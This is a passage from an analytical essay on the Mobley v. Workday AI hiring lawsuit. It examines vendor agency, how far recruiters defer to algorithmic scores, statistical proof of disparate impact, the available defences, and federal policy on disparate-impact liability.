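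Workday developed the configuration argument in its opposition to class certification, filed on 10 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026), Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It told the court that two companies had built the three features and trained them on different data. It added that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and the nearly 500 that had not.

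Those figures weaken an inference that Lin drew in 2024. She found it plausible that Workday's software had caused Mobley's rejections, partly because Workday was the "common denominator" among more than 100 of them. If fewer than a fifth of the employers in the declarations had enabled a challenged feature, applying through Workday's platform is poor evidence that a model scored the application. However, the figures do not rule out an effect on older applicants. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so detecting an effect would require comparing how often older and younger people advanced, with and without the features.

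The plaintiffs' lawyers did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the filings. Before November, in their March 2026 complaint, they alleged that Workday exercises "delegated authority over the hiring process" by screening, ranking and filtering applicants, and that employers rely on the results. They also alleged that the tools "are designed, developed, maintained, and controlled from its California headquarters" (HR Dive, 2026). They made the second allegation to support their claims under California law. It also answers part of the configuration argument, because a customer can adjust a feature's settings while Workday keeps control of the model, but it does not show that any recruiter acted on a score.

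### Whether a human's final say breaks the chain

Chang relies on two Supreme Court decisions to argue that a recruiter's final say does not protect the vendor. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for promotion to pass a written exam before it considered them further. About 54 percent of the Black candidates passed, compared with about 80 percent of the white candidates. The agency then chose among those who passed, promoting about 23 percent of all Black candidates and 14 percent of all white candidates. The state argued that this result defeated the discrimination claim. The Supreme Court held that Black candidates who failed the exam could still challenge it, because Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete as well as the group's overall success.

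A recruiter's fair final choices therefore do not excuse a discriminatory initial screen. But applicants who failed the exam in *Teal* could go no further, whereas an applicant with a poor match rating can still be interviewed if a recruiter reads the file and disagrees with the rating. *Teal* therefore applies most clearly where a low score keeps a recruiter from seeing the file.

*Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) is closer to the case of a recruiter who sees the score while reading the file. A hospital's head of human resources dismissed Vincent Staub, a technician and Army reservist, partly because of an accusation by supervisors who were hostile to his military service. She had reviewed his personnel file and made the decision herself. The Supreme Court held that her exercise of judgment did not prevent the supervisors' biased act from being a proximate cause of the dismissal, meaning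 a cause close enough for legal liability. By analogy, when a recruiter relies on a biased score, the score can still be a proximate cause of the decision even if the recruiter also considers the rest of the file.

*Staub*, however, concerned intentional discrimination under a statute that protects members of the armed forces. The hospital was liable only if a supervisor had acted out of hostility to military service and had intended to get the employee fired. Lin has dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, so Mobley can rely only on the reasoning about causation in *Staub*.

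Neither decision settles whether a vendor is an agent. Both concerned the employer's liability, and the Court did not ask whether the supplier of the exam or the accusation was liable as an agent. The First Circuit's decision on police promotion exams shows that these questions are separate. The officers' claims against the cities continued, but the state division that wrote the exam was not their employer under Title VII. Chang merges the two questions by arguing that the recruiter's final say does not rule out agency because a biased input remains actionable. But an unfair letter of reference can lead an employer to reject someone without making the letter's writer the employer's agent. To hold the vendor liable, an applicant has to show both that the score contributed to the rejection and that the employer had delegated part of the decision to the vendor.

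### Decisional weight

Chang's test for delegation is "decisional weight", or how much the vendor's output counts in the decision. A candidate database supplied without scoring or filtering has none, while software that rejects people before any human sees their files has a great deal. The weight of a recommendation depends on whether recruiters in practice follow it or treat it as one input among several. If recruiters are free to disagree but almost never do, Chang gives the recommendation the same weight as an automatic rejection and regards the vendor as an agent. The EU's highest court reasoned similarly about credit scores in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling.

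Chang suggests two kinds of public evidence that would let an applicant plausibly allege such rubber-stamping at the start of a case. One is a vendor's claim that its product reduces recruiters' screening time by a stated percentage, and the other is statistical evidence that recruiters never interview anyone below a certain score. The statistics are more useful, because software that merely arranges the files well can also save recruiters time.

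Plaintiffs may have to prove more under this test than under Lin's idea of participation. A score that changes one decision in twenty participates in the process but carries little weight. Decisional weight also makes the vendor's legal status depend on how its customers behave. The same feature could make Workday the agent of an employer whose recruiters follow the ratings, but not of one whose recruiters ignore them. That is close to Workday's argument that a court must judge agency job by job, and it is hard to reconcile with Chang's view that liability follows the product family.

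An employer's own description of its hiring process does not establish how much weight a score had. See and Tyman expect that most employers would not describe their use of these tools as delegation, but an employer may sincerely believe that its recruiters exercise judgment when they rarely do. The rate at which recruiters overrule the software can also be misleading. A recruiter who agrees with 98 of 100 recommendations may be deferring to them or may have reached the same conclusions independently. To distinguish the two, the recruiter's decisions must be compared with decisions that people make without seeing the recommendations, as in experiments on human reviewers.

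Decisional weight can show that an employer gave up part of a decision, but however great that weight is, the plaintiff must still prove the other elements of agency. Suppose a company publishes a model for anyone to download, and an employer uses it to reject applicants automatically. Chang accepts that the publisher is not the employer's agent, because nothing in their relationship amounts to an agreement to act for the employer.

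### One vacancy under five designs

Suppose 5,000 people apply for a job and the employer interviews 50 of them. The table shows who decides under five designs of the vendor's software, and which records would reveal it.

| Design | What happens to the 5,000 | Who decides | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain database | Recruiters search and read the files, then choose 50 | The employer | Searches, files opened, and the user who entered each rejection |
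| Employer-set knockout rule | The software rejects 3,000 people who lack a required license; recruiters choose 50 of the other 2,000 | The employer, which wrote the rule | Settings history, with the author and date of the rule, and the rule behind each rejection |
| Score beside every file | Recruiters open all 5,000 files with the vendor's score in view and choose 50 | The recruiters, and the vendor's model to the extent that they follow it | Scores on display, time spent on each file, and interview rates by score |
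| Ranked list, top 500 opened | Recruiters open 500 files and choose 50; nobody opens the other 4,500 | The model determines which 500 people get a reading; recruiters decide where to stop and whom to interview | Ranks at the time, files opened, and who chose the sort order |
| Automatic rejection | The software rejects the 4,500 people with the lowest scores; recruiters choose 50 of the other 500 | The model for the 4,500, under a setting the employer enabled; recruiters for the rest | Rejections entered by a system account, the score, cut-off and model version for each, and any reversals |

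The vendor of the plain database is in the same position as the spreadsheet maker. So is the vendor of the knockout software, provided the employer really chose the rule. The claim that the employer set the criteria is weaker if the settings history shows that the vendor supplied the rule as a default and nobody at the employer reviewed it.

Whether the software ranks applicants or rejects them automatically, nobody reads the files of 4,500 of the 4,950 unsuccessful applicants, or about 91 percent. If the score determines the ranking, they are the same 4,500 people in both cases. The only difference is that a recruiter with the ranked list could have opened the 501st file. That unused option helps to show that the employer kept the control that the law of agency requires, but it does little to show that the recruiter decided about the person in 501st place. Under *Teal*, a Black applicant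 whom the model ranked 3,000th could still challenge the ranking, even if the final 50 include a proportionate number of Black applicants.

When recruiters see a score beside every file, even complete records may not show whether the score determined their choices. Suppose 1,000 applicants have high scores and receive 45 of the 50 interviews. Their interview rate is 4.5 percent, against 0.125 percent for the other 4,000, a ratio of 36 to 1. The recruiters may have followed the score, or the score may reflect qualifications they would have looked for anyway. An employer could find out which by hiding the score on a random sample of files. If the gap nearly disappeared in that sample, the recruiters had been following the score. Reading times would also help, since a recruiter who spends five seconds on a file has probably assessed little besides the score.

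In Mobley's case, Workday and its customers control different parts of this evidence. Workday hosts the applicant data. It told Lin that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, if the customer consents, which rating Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. But it says it has no access to information about how customers reviewed applications or what they did with them. Its contracts bar it from accessing applicants' confidential data, except under a court order. By March 2025, Mobley had begun serving subpoenas on dozens of customers. On Workday's account, its records may show that a model scored an applicant, but only the employer can show whether a recruiter opened the application.

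## Whether human reviewers follow the recommendation

The assistive defence depends on the claim that recruiters see the score but form their own judgment of the applicant. Researchers have tested versions of this claim on paid volunteers, on hiring professionals and in the records of working recruiters. Most found that recommendations change people's choices, but the size of the effect varies widely, and some professionals ignore the software altogether.

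### An experiment with biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to act as recruiters. They found the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The jobs were either well paid, such as construction manager, or low paid, such as housekeeper. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was an unqualified decoy, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who chose it. The remaining participants had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, which revealed a preference.

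Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with each of three simulated recommendations, in random order. The neutral one favored neither group. The severely biased one recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderately biased one matched or reversed the preference for White candidates that the team had measured in three language models. Those models are now old, but the experiment measured how people respond to bias.

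The table gives the estimated share of choices that favored White candidates, from the 1,526 usable trials.

| Recommendation | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately biased toward White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely biased toward White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately biased toward the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely biased toward the other group | 9% | 14% |

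Under moderate bias, people favored White candidates about as often as the AI did. For well-paid jobs, for example, the AI favored them 74 percent of the time and participants 75 percent. The 90 percent figure applies only to severe bias in well-paid jobs.

The design made it easy to follow the AI, because the four real candidates were equally good and participants gave up nothing by using its recommendation as a tie-breaker. The jobs were hypothetical, and most participants had little or no hiring experience. The results are good evidence that a recommendation can settle the choice between similar applicants, who are common in a large pool. They are weaker evidence on whether a professional would turn down a clearly better applicant because of a low score.

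The AI's recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor. These participants were about 45 percent less likely to favor White candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI severely favored the other group. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. A recruiter who testifies that she paid little attention to the scores may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

One possible remedy was an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. The evidence for it is weaker than suggested by the trade magazine HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, which reported a 13 percent drop in bias. People who took the test before choosing made less stereotypical choices, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The reported effect also concerned how choices varied with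 the status of the job, not how closely people followed the AI.

Participants resisted a bias more easily when it matched familiar stereotypes. Those who considered the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 percent on average when the severe bias matched the stereotypes, but by 49 percent when it ran against them. People may therefore discount a bias they recognize, but a recruiter who sees one score at a time has little chance to notice a pattern.

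### Professionals who overrule the software

Human-resources and banking professionals followed the AI much less closely in an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The 1,411 participants, from Germany and Italy, each chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or played a game that tested whether they repaid a loan, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. Some professionals worked without AI. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favored men and Germans.

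Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, the professionals favored women overall, but with the generic AI they favored men. An AI can therefore have a discriminatory effect even when people often override it, because small influences in the same direction can add up over many decisions. However, the task was artificial, and the researchers had warned participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

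The best evidence for the assistive defence comes from *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which studied 58,765 real vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, the software shows a Jobindex recruiter 100 recommended people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter can use the list or skip it and search by hand. Between April 2023 and July 2025, recruiters skipped it for 21,695 vacancies, or 37 percent.

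Recruiters who did consult the list also changed its gender balance, so they were evidently not just passing on the software's choices. Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so that 1 means equal chances. The ratio was 0.71 for the AI's top recommendations, 0.79 for the people whom recruiters contacted from the list, and 0.85 once the recruiters had added people they found themselves. When recruiters skipped the list, it was 0.81.

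Jobindex recruiters decide for themselves when to use the list, so the vacancies where they use it may differ in other ways from those where they don't. Their task also differs from screening, because they search a database for 15 to 25 promising people rather than reject applicants from a queue. This is closer to Workday's Fetch, which suggests people for openings, than to Candidate Skills Match, which rates incoming applications. A recruiter with a ranked list of 5,000 applications has more reason to stop reading where the high scores end.

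Recruiters who often override the software's recommendations do not necessarily judge well. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on hiring software, cites a study of 15 service companies in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test tended to get worse hires. An employer that trusts such findings has a business reason to discourage overrides. Doing so would give its recruiters less real control over the final decision and strengthen the argument that the employer has delegated it.

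### Applicants whom recruiters never consider

Recruiters may carefully review the top candidates but leave the rest to the software. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments at micro1, a recruitment company whose software interviews applicants and rates their skills. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the company.

In one experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an automated interview. Some recruiters saw only each applicant's résumé and a score based on its keywords, while others also saw the AI's interview report. Those with the report chose people whose résumé scores were 5.55 points lower on average, but who were 25 percentage points more likely to have at least a mid-level rating on every skill. They had set aside one automated score in favor of another automated assessment. The report linked to the interview video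 and transcript, but recruiters typically did not open them.

Relying on the report was reasonable. Hiring managers, who did not know which recruiters had seen it, passed 46 percent of the applicants chosen with the report and 29 percent of those chosen without it. But the question of delegation depends more on whether the recruiter formed a separate judgment than on whether the AI's advice was good.

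The other experiment followed a single vacancy for a junior software engineer. Micro1 invited 25,536 applicants to the automated interview, and 19,133 did not complete it. Recruiters had those people's résumés and could have shortlisted any of them, but did not consider them. They had to choose 35 finalists and concentrated on the 287 people the software had marked as passing. The 19,133 had skipped a required step, so their exclusion resembles the result of an employer's knockout rule. That explanation does not apply to the 6,116 people who completed the interview but did not pass. All of them remained available for individual review, as Workday says of every applicant on its platform, but they had little chance of being chosen.

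The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, found a similar pattern among British employers. Most regarded their tools as decision support because a manager reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says the evidence often suggested that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring applicants' scores or answers. In one case study, the software marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but looks at the greens first and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red applicants as automated, even though a person clicked the button, but it accepts that a human is meaningfully involved when a recruiter reviews every applicant's score and answers and can also consult other material such as CVs.

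These findings cover more than 30 employers that, according to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, took part voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO did not audit them or publish figures for how many low-scoring files managers opened. It was applying data-protection law, not the US law of agency.

Interviews with recruiters suggest one reason employers may overestimate human control. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals in late 2025. The recruiters believed they had final authority, but AI was writing job requirements, interview rubrics and summaries of candidates. Even a recruiter who carefully weighs an AI-written summary is judging material the AI has already selected. The sample is small, and most participants used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the study does not show how often recruiters follow a vendor's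 score.

### Measuring deference in a lawsuit

None of these studies shows how Workday's customers used its features. Aylin Caliskan, senior author on the University of Washington experiment, said that "getting access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible", HRD reported. Plaintiffs can subpoena such data from employers, and four measurements would help a court interpret it.

The most obvious is the override rate, the share of recommendations that recruiters reject. It is also the easiest to misread. Suppose software recommends 100 of 1,000 applicants, and two recruiters each choose 100 people from the same pool:

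- The careful recruiter reads every file. She chooses 80 of the recommended applicants and 20 others.
- The careless recruiter accepts the list unread, except that he replaces 20 of the names with friends of current employees.

Each of the two recruiters overrode the software on 40 of the 1,000 applicants, turning down 20 it recommended and choosing 20 it did not, for an override rate of 4 percent. Even a recruiter who picked 100 names at random would agree with the software about 82 percent of the time, because both would reject most of the same people.

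Comparing each recruiter's choices with and without visible scores would help tell the careful recruiter from the careless one. If the careful recruiter's agreement stayed at 96 percent without the scores, the score had not been changing her decisions overall. If the careless recruiter's agreement fell from 96 to 88 percent, the score had been changing a net 8 of his decisions in every 100. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that undue influence is hard to prove when no one knows what the correct decision would have been. The comparison avoids this problem because it tests only whether the score changed the decision. But it requires new applications, and recruiters who know they are being watched may read more carefully than usual. The ICO's *Human review* also suggests deliberately giving reviewers misleading information to see whether their review is meaningful.

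The share of low-scored files that recruiters opened is more direct evidence, because a recruiter cannot have judged the contents of a file she never saw. If recruiters opened 95 percent of high-scored files and 3 percent of low-scored ones, the score largely determined who received a review. But "opened" needs a careful definition, because recruiters at Jobindex could contact someone after reading only the short summary in the search results. They may therefore have seen part of a file they never clicked on.

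Comparing the time recruiters spend on high-scoring and low-scoring files is more useful than looking at the average, because an average of 40 seconds could combine two minutes on each promising file with three seconds on each of the others. A short reading time can be legitimate if the applicant plainly lacks a required license. A longer one does not prove that the recruiter judged independently, since participants in the University of Washington experiment had about a minute for each qualified résumé and still followed the AI. Software logs may also count time when the file was open but the recruiter was doing something else.

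The fourth measurement is a jump in the interview rate at a particular score. Suppose an employer interviewed 15 of the 500 applicants who scored 69 and 90 of the 500 who scored 70. The rate rises from 3 to 18 percent, although one point can hardly reflect such a large difference in ability. If recruiters had treated the score as one consideration among several, the rate should have risen gradually. A jump is strong evidence that the cut-off itself affected decisions, if nothing else changed at that score.

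This test uses past records, so it does not depend on what recruiters remember. But it needs many applicants near the cut-off, and it can miss recruiters who follow the score closely without using a fixed limit. It also does not show whether the vendor or the employer chose the cut-off. For Candidate Skills Match, the test would most naturally be applied at the boundary between two ratings, such as "fair" and "good", if Workday's records preserve a more precise score behind them.

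## Proving that a tool disadvantages a protected group

Recruiters can follow a vendor's score exactly without anyone breaking the law. An applicant who sues must also show that the score disadvantages a protected group and identify the practice that causes the disadvantage. For software, that practice might be a single feature, such as Candidate Skills Match, or the cut-off that an employer applies to its ratings. In May 2025, Judge Lin treated Workday's AI recommendation system as one policy for the age claim. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* reports that she called the system's effect on applicants over forty "the critical issue". She has not yet seen evidence that would settle it.

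### Two ways to measure a disparity

Suppose 1,000 people apply to one employer, and software passes everyone who scores above a cut-off. It passes 120 of the 400 applicants aged forty or over (30 percent) and 300 of the 600 younger applicants (50 percent).

The simplest measure divides one rate by the other, which gives 0.6. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of a disparate impact. The older applicants would need 160 passes to reach that ratio. The Guidelines concern race, sex and ethnic group and do not cover the age discrimination statute, so the four-fifths figure applies only by analogy in an age case.

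The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. If 3 of 10 older applicants and 5 of 10 younger ones had passed, it would still be 0.6, but two more passes would close the gap. A significance test measures how easily chance could produce the difference if age had no effect:

1. Overall, 420 of the 1,000 applicants passed, or 42 percent.
2. If both groups really had that pass rate, the standard error of the difference between them would be √(0.42 × 0.58 × (1/400 + 1/600)), or about 3.19 percentage points. This is the typical size of a gap due to chance.
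3. The actual gap of 20 points is about 6.3 standard errors.

In *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 case on jury selection, the Supreme Court said that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make chance a suspect explanation. A gap of 6.3 standard errors would arise by chance less than one time in a billion. With ten applicants in each group, the same rates give a gap of only 0.9 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance.

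Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If 49 percent of 100,000 older applicants passed and 50 percent of 100,000 younger ones did, the gap would be about 4.5 standard errors, but the ratio of the pass rates would be 0.98. A vendor with thousands of customers can easily hold that much data, so statistical significance alone would be weak evidence that its tool does appreciable harm.

### What the arithmetic leaves unproved

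Ruling out chance does not show that the score caused the gap. Suppose the 1,000 applications were for two jobs, one easier to get than the other:

| | Older applicants who passed | Younger applicants who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Easier job | 60 of 100 (60%) | 270 of 450 (60%) |
| Harder job | 60 of 300 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| Both jobs | 120 of 400 (30%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |

The totals are the same as before, but within each job the two groups did equally well, so the whole gap comes from which jobs people applied for. An analyst therefore has to compare applicants for the same job, which becomes harder when a case pools data from hundreds of employers.

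Other rules in the same pipeline can produce a gap. If the employer turned away anyone without a recent certificate, that rule might account for the whole gap. Repeated applications also distort the test, because it assumes that every outcome is independent. If 40 people sent all 400 of the older group's applications, the true figure could be far below 6.3.

Older applicants might also be less likely to have a skill that the job requires. In that case the disparity is real and the score may have caused it, but the defendant can try to justify it.

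### How Mobley pleaded a disparity without the data

Mobley had no pass rates when he filed his complaint, because Workday and its customers held them. He did not need them at that stage, since the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not require him to plead a full prima facie case of discrimination. He cited the number and timing of his rejections and alleged that Workday's tools relied on biased training data and reflected employers' own biases. He also alleged that Workday's personality tests were likely to reveal mental-health conditions and screen out people with depression or anxiety.

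The strength of more than 100 rejections as evidence depends on how hard the jobs were to get. If every application had a 5 percent chance of success, about one applicant in 170 would be rejected 100 times in a row. At 2 percent, about one in eight would be. Mobley alleged that he met the requirements, which makes his rejections stronger evidence. But one man's record contains no comparison between groups, so it cannot show whether age, race, disability or something else was responsible. The complaint addresses this gap with its allegation about training data, since a model trained on biased decisions can repeat them, but Mobley will need evidence that Workday's models did so.

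A model can also disadvantage a group through a proxy, which is data that tends to accompany membership in the group. In March 2026 Lin dismissed the disability claim of one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint did not describe how the tools disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. According to HR Dive (2026), the plaintiffs then alleged that the tools took in employment gaps, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. Lin let the amended claim proceed in June, according to People of Color in Tech (2026), citing Reuters.

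A screening model can disadvantage people with a disability without identifying the disability. Bussing had doubted that screening software could reveal cancer or asthma, but a model that lowers the score of everybody with a gap in employment may lower the scores of people who stopped work for chemotherapy. Workday's statement that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" race, age or disability is a good answer to a charge of intentional discrimination, but it does not rule out this kind of harm. A model that never receives an applicant's age can still mark down applicants with early graduation dates.

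Disability claims may also need less statistical proof. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers tests that screen out "an individual with a disability" as well as those that screen out a class, so one applicant may be able to show how a test excluded him.

To win at trial on race or age, the plaintiffs will need group data, which they will have to analyze themselves. In June 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias-testing data. The plaintiffs should still be able to seek the applications and scores, because the privilege ordinarily covers confidential communications, not the underlying facts. But the ruling deprives them of the quickest evidence of what Workday knew, and it gives other vendors and employers a reason to run audits through their lawyers, as Bussing advises.

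### Whose business necessity counts?

In the second step of Title VII's test, the defendant justifies a practice as job related and necessary to the business. Congress wrote this step with employers in mind. Workday is not filling the jobs Mobley applied for, so it cannot point to a position of its own. No ruling in *Mobley* has yet addressed this problem.

If a vendor such as Workday is liable because it performs the employer's function, it should be able to use the employer's justification as its defense. A defense based on the vendor's own commercial needs, such as avoiding the cost of building a separate model for every customer, is hard to reconcile with the statute, because those needs have nothing to do with whether a score predicts good nursing. Employers' needs differ, so a vendor could successfully defend the same software for one job but not for another. For example, if a model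 marks down people who have changed jobs often, a hospital that spends a year training each recruit might be able to justify that, but a warehouse hiring for six weeks before Christmas probably could not.

The Uniform Guidelines recognize three kinds of evidence that a test is job related, which the Office of Legal Counsel sets out in its June 2026 opinion:

- Criterion-related validity is a statistical link between scores and performance at work.
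- Content validity means that the test samples the job itself, as a typing test does for a typist.
- Construct validity means that the test measures a trait, such as patience, that matters for the job.

A résumé score is not a sample of the work, so a vendor would probably look for a link between scores and job performance. But the employer usually holds the performance reviews, and neither party knows how rejected applicants would have performed, so an employer that hires only high scorers cannot easily discover that low scorers would have been just as good.

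The vendor also cannot validate a model once and apply the result everywhere. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court faulted an employer for using tests in jobs that its validation study had not covered, without showing that those jobs resembled the ones it had studied. Under the Guidelines, a test publisher's reputation or promotional literature cannot replace evidence of validity.

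The vendor is better placed than the employer to look for a less harmful alternative, because it can train several versions of a model and compare their effects, but the timing affects its legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters had outscored others. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, since the city had no strong basis for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. A vendor that compares models before release is therefore in a safer legal position than one that discards a ranking after seeing who scored highest.

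The Office of Legal Counsel argues for a stricter view, that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a vendor could break the law by choosing one of two equally accurate models because it does less harm to a racial group. This is hard to reconcile with Title VII, which makes defendants liable for refusing such an alternative.

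### Reasonable factors other than age

Mobley's collective action concerns age, where the defence is easier. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act permits distinctions based on "reasonable factors other than age". In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the statute but said a reasonable factor is enough, even if the employer could have reached its goal with less harm. In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), it held that the business-necessity test does not apply in age cases and that the employer must prove the factor was reasonable.

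In the nurse example, a vendor facing an age claim would have to persuade the court that considering frequent job changes was reasonable, but would not have to prove business necessity by showing that such changes make someone a worse nurse. The plaintiff could not win just by pointing to a fairer model. Age plaintiffs also cannot use the Civil Rights Act of 1991's exception for decision processes whose elements are impossible to separate, because Congress did not extend the Act to age claims. They may have to argue that the model as a whole is the specific practice they are challenging.

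Even the easier defence requires the defendant to identify the factor it relied on. An employer that excluded people for lacking a software skill can explain why the skill mattered, but if it can report only a score of 41, the court has no factor to assess. If the score was based on years since graduation, the vendor can cite *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), which distinguished years of service from age, but it would still have to explain why a recent degree makes someone a better employee.

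### Can job applicants bring age-impact claims?

Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot bring these claims. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2016), the full Eleventh Circuit ruled against a 49-year-old who had applied for a sales job. Under the company's résumé-screening guidelines, the ideal candidate was two or three years out of college, and reviewers were to avoid people with eight to ten years in sales. In *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp.* (2019), the full Seventh Circuit ruled against a 58-year-old lawyer who had applied for a post limited to people with no more than seven years' experience.

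Both courts relied on the wording of the provision that supports disparate-impact claims. It forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that would deprive "any individual" of opportunities "or otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee". The majorities read "otherwise" as showing that the individual must already be an employee. They also noted that Congress added "applicants for employment" to the matching provision of Title VII in 1972 but never made that change to the age statute.

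In 2017 the federal district court now hearing *Mobley* reached the opposite result in *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers*, a suit over the accounting firm's recruitment of young graduates. The firm settled in 2021 for nearly $12 million. In February 2026 the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of an advocacy group for older Americans, urged Lin to follow *Rabin*. According to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026), the foundation argued that "any individual" includes applicants and that the Supreme Court had interpreted identical words in *Griggs*.

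*Griggs* helps the applicants because the Court decided it before Congress added "applicants for employment" to Title VII in 1972. But the workers in that case already had jobs at Duke Power and wanted better ones, so the Court did not have to decide whether outside applicants could sue. The amendment is also ambiguous, since Congress may have been confirming what it thought the law already was.

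Lin sided with the applicants on 6 March 2026. Workday had argued that Congress's failure to pass bills covering applicants showed that the existing law excluded them. Lin replied that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. A failed bill is weak evidence, since legislators may vote against it because they think it unnecessary. Two full appeals courts have reached the same conclusion as Workday, so its position is stronger than Bussing suggests in calling it contrary to decades of legal analysis.

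Workday asked Lin to let the Ninth Circuit decide the issue immediately. She refused in July because an appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The parties were already exchanging evidence, and the plaintiffs had amended their complaint. If the Ninth Circuit eventually agrees with *Kleber*, the age claim will fail however strong the statistics are, but the race and disability claims would survive because they rest on other statutes.

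### The federal government turns against disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate-impact theory in civil-rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In the order, Trump objected that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. The Justice Department later quoted this wording, but it overstates the effect of Title VII, which lets the defendant justify the practice.

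The EEOC formally adopted the policy on 4 June 2026. Its new enforcement plan committed the agency to dropping the disparate-impact theory from investigations and never suing on it, as The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) explains. Five days later, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel provided a constitutional argument for the policy at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas.

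The Office of Legal Counsel argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will be tempted to hire by race, because almost every hiring practice affects some groups more than others. In its view, the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the government cannot evade that ban by pressuring private companies to do so. The office concludes that officials and judges should avoid a conflict with the Constitution by reading Title VII as a means of exposing probable intentional discrimination. It borrows that approach from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed a provision of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intent.

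For hiring software, this reading would matter more than any of the office's individual limits on impact claims. A scoring model can produce a disparity of 6.3 standard errors without anyone intending it, and if liability depends on probable intent, that disparity will rarely be enough to establish it. The office would also accept as a "business necessity" anything "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, a standard that almost any score with some connection to the job would meet. It considers the Guidelines' validation rules unlawful too, citing the 34 items of documentation they list as essential for a criterion-related study.

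The argument is weakest in its treatment of the text. Title VII requires the defendant to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related, and Congress defined that word to include the burden of persuasion. A presumption that selection procedures are job related would shift much of that burden back to the plaintiff, where *Wards Cove* had put it before Congress intervened. The office again cites *Wards Cove* to support its rule that an alternative must be equally effective and no more costly. But Congress tied this part of the test to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided that case. The office can partly answer this objection because the passage it cites repeats a 1988 opinion by four justices.

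*Griggs* is another obstacle, because the lower courts there had found no discriminatory intent. The office responds that the facts suggested a serious risk of such intent, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts may explain why the case was easy, but the Supreme Court's stated reason for its ruling was that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and "not simply the motivation".

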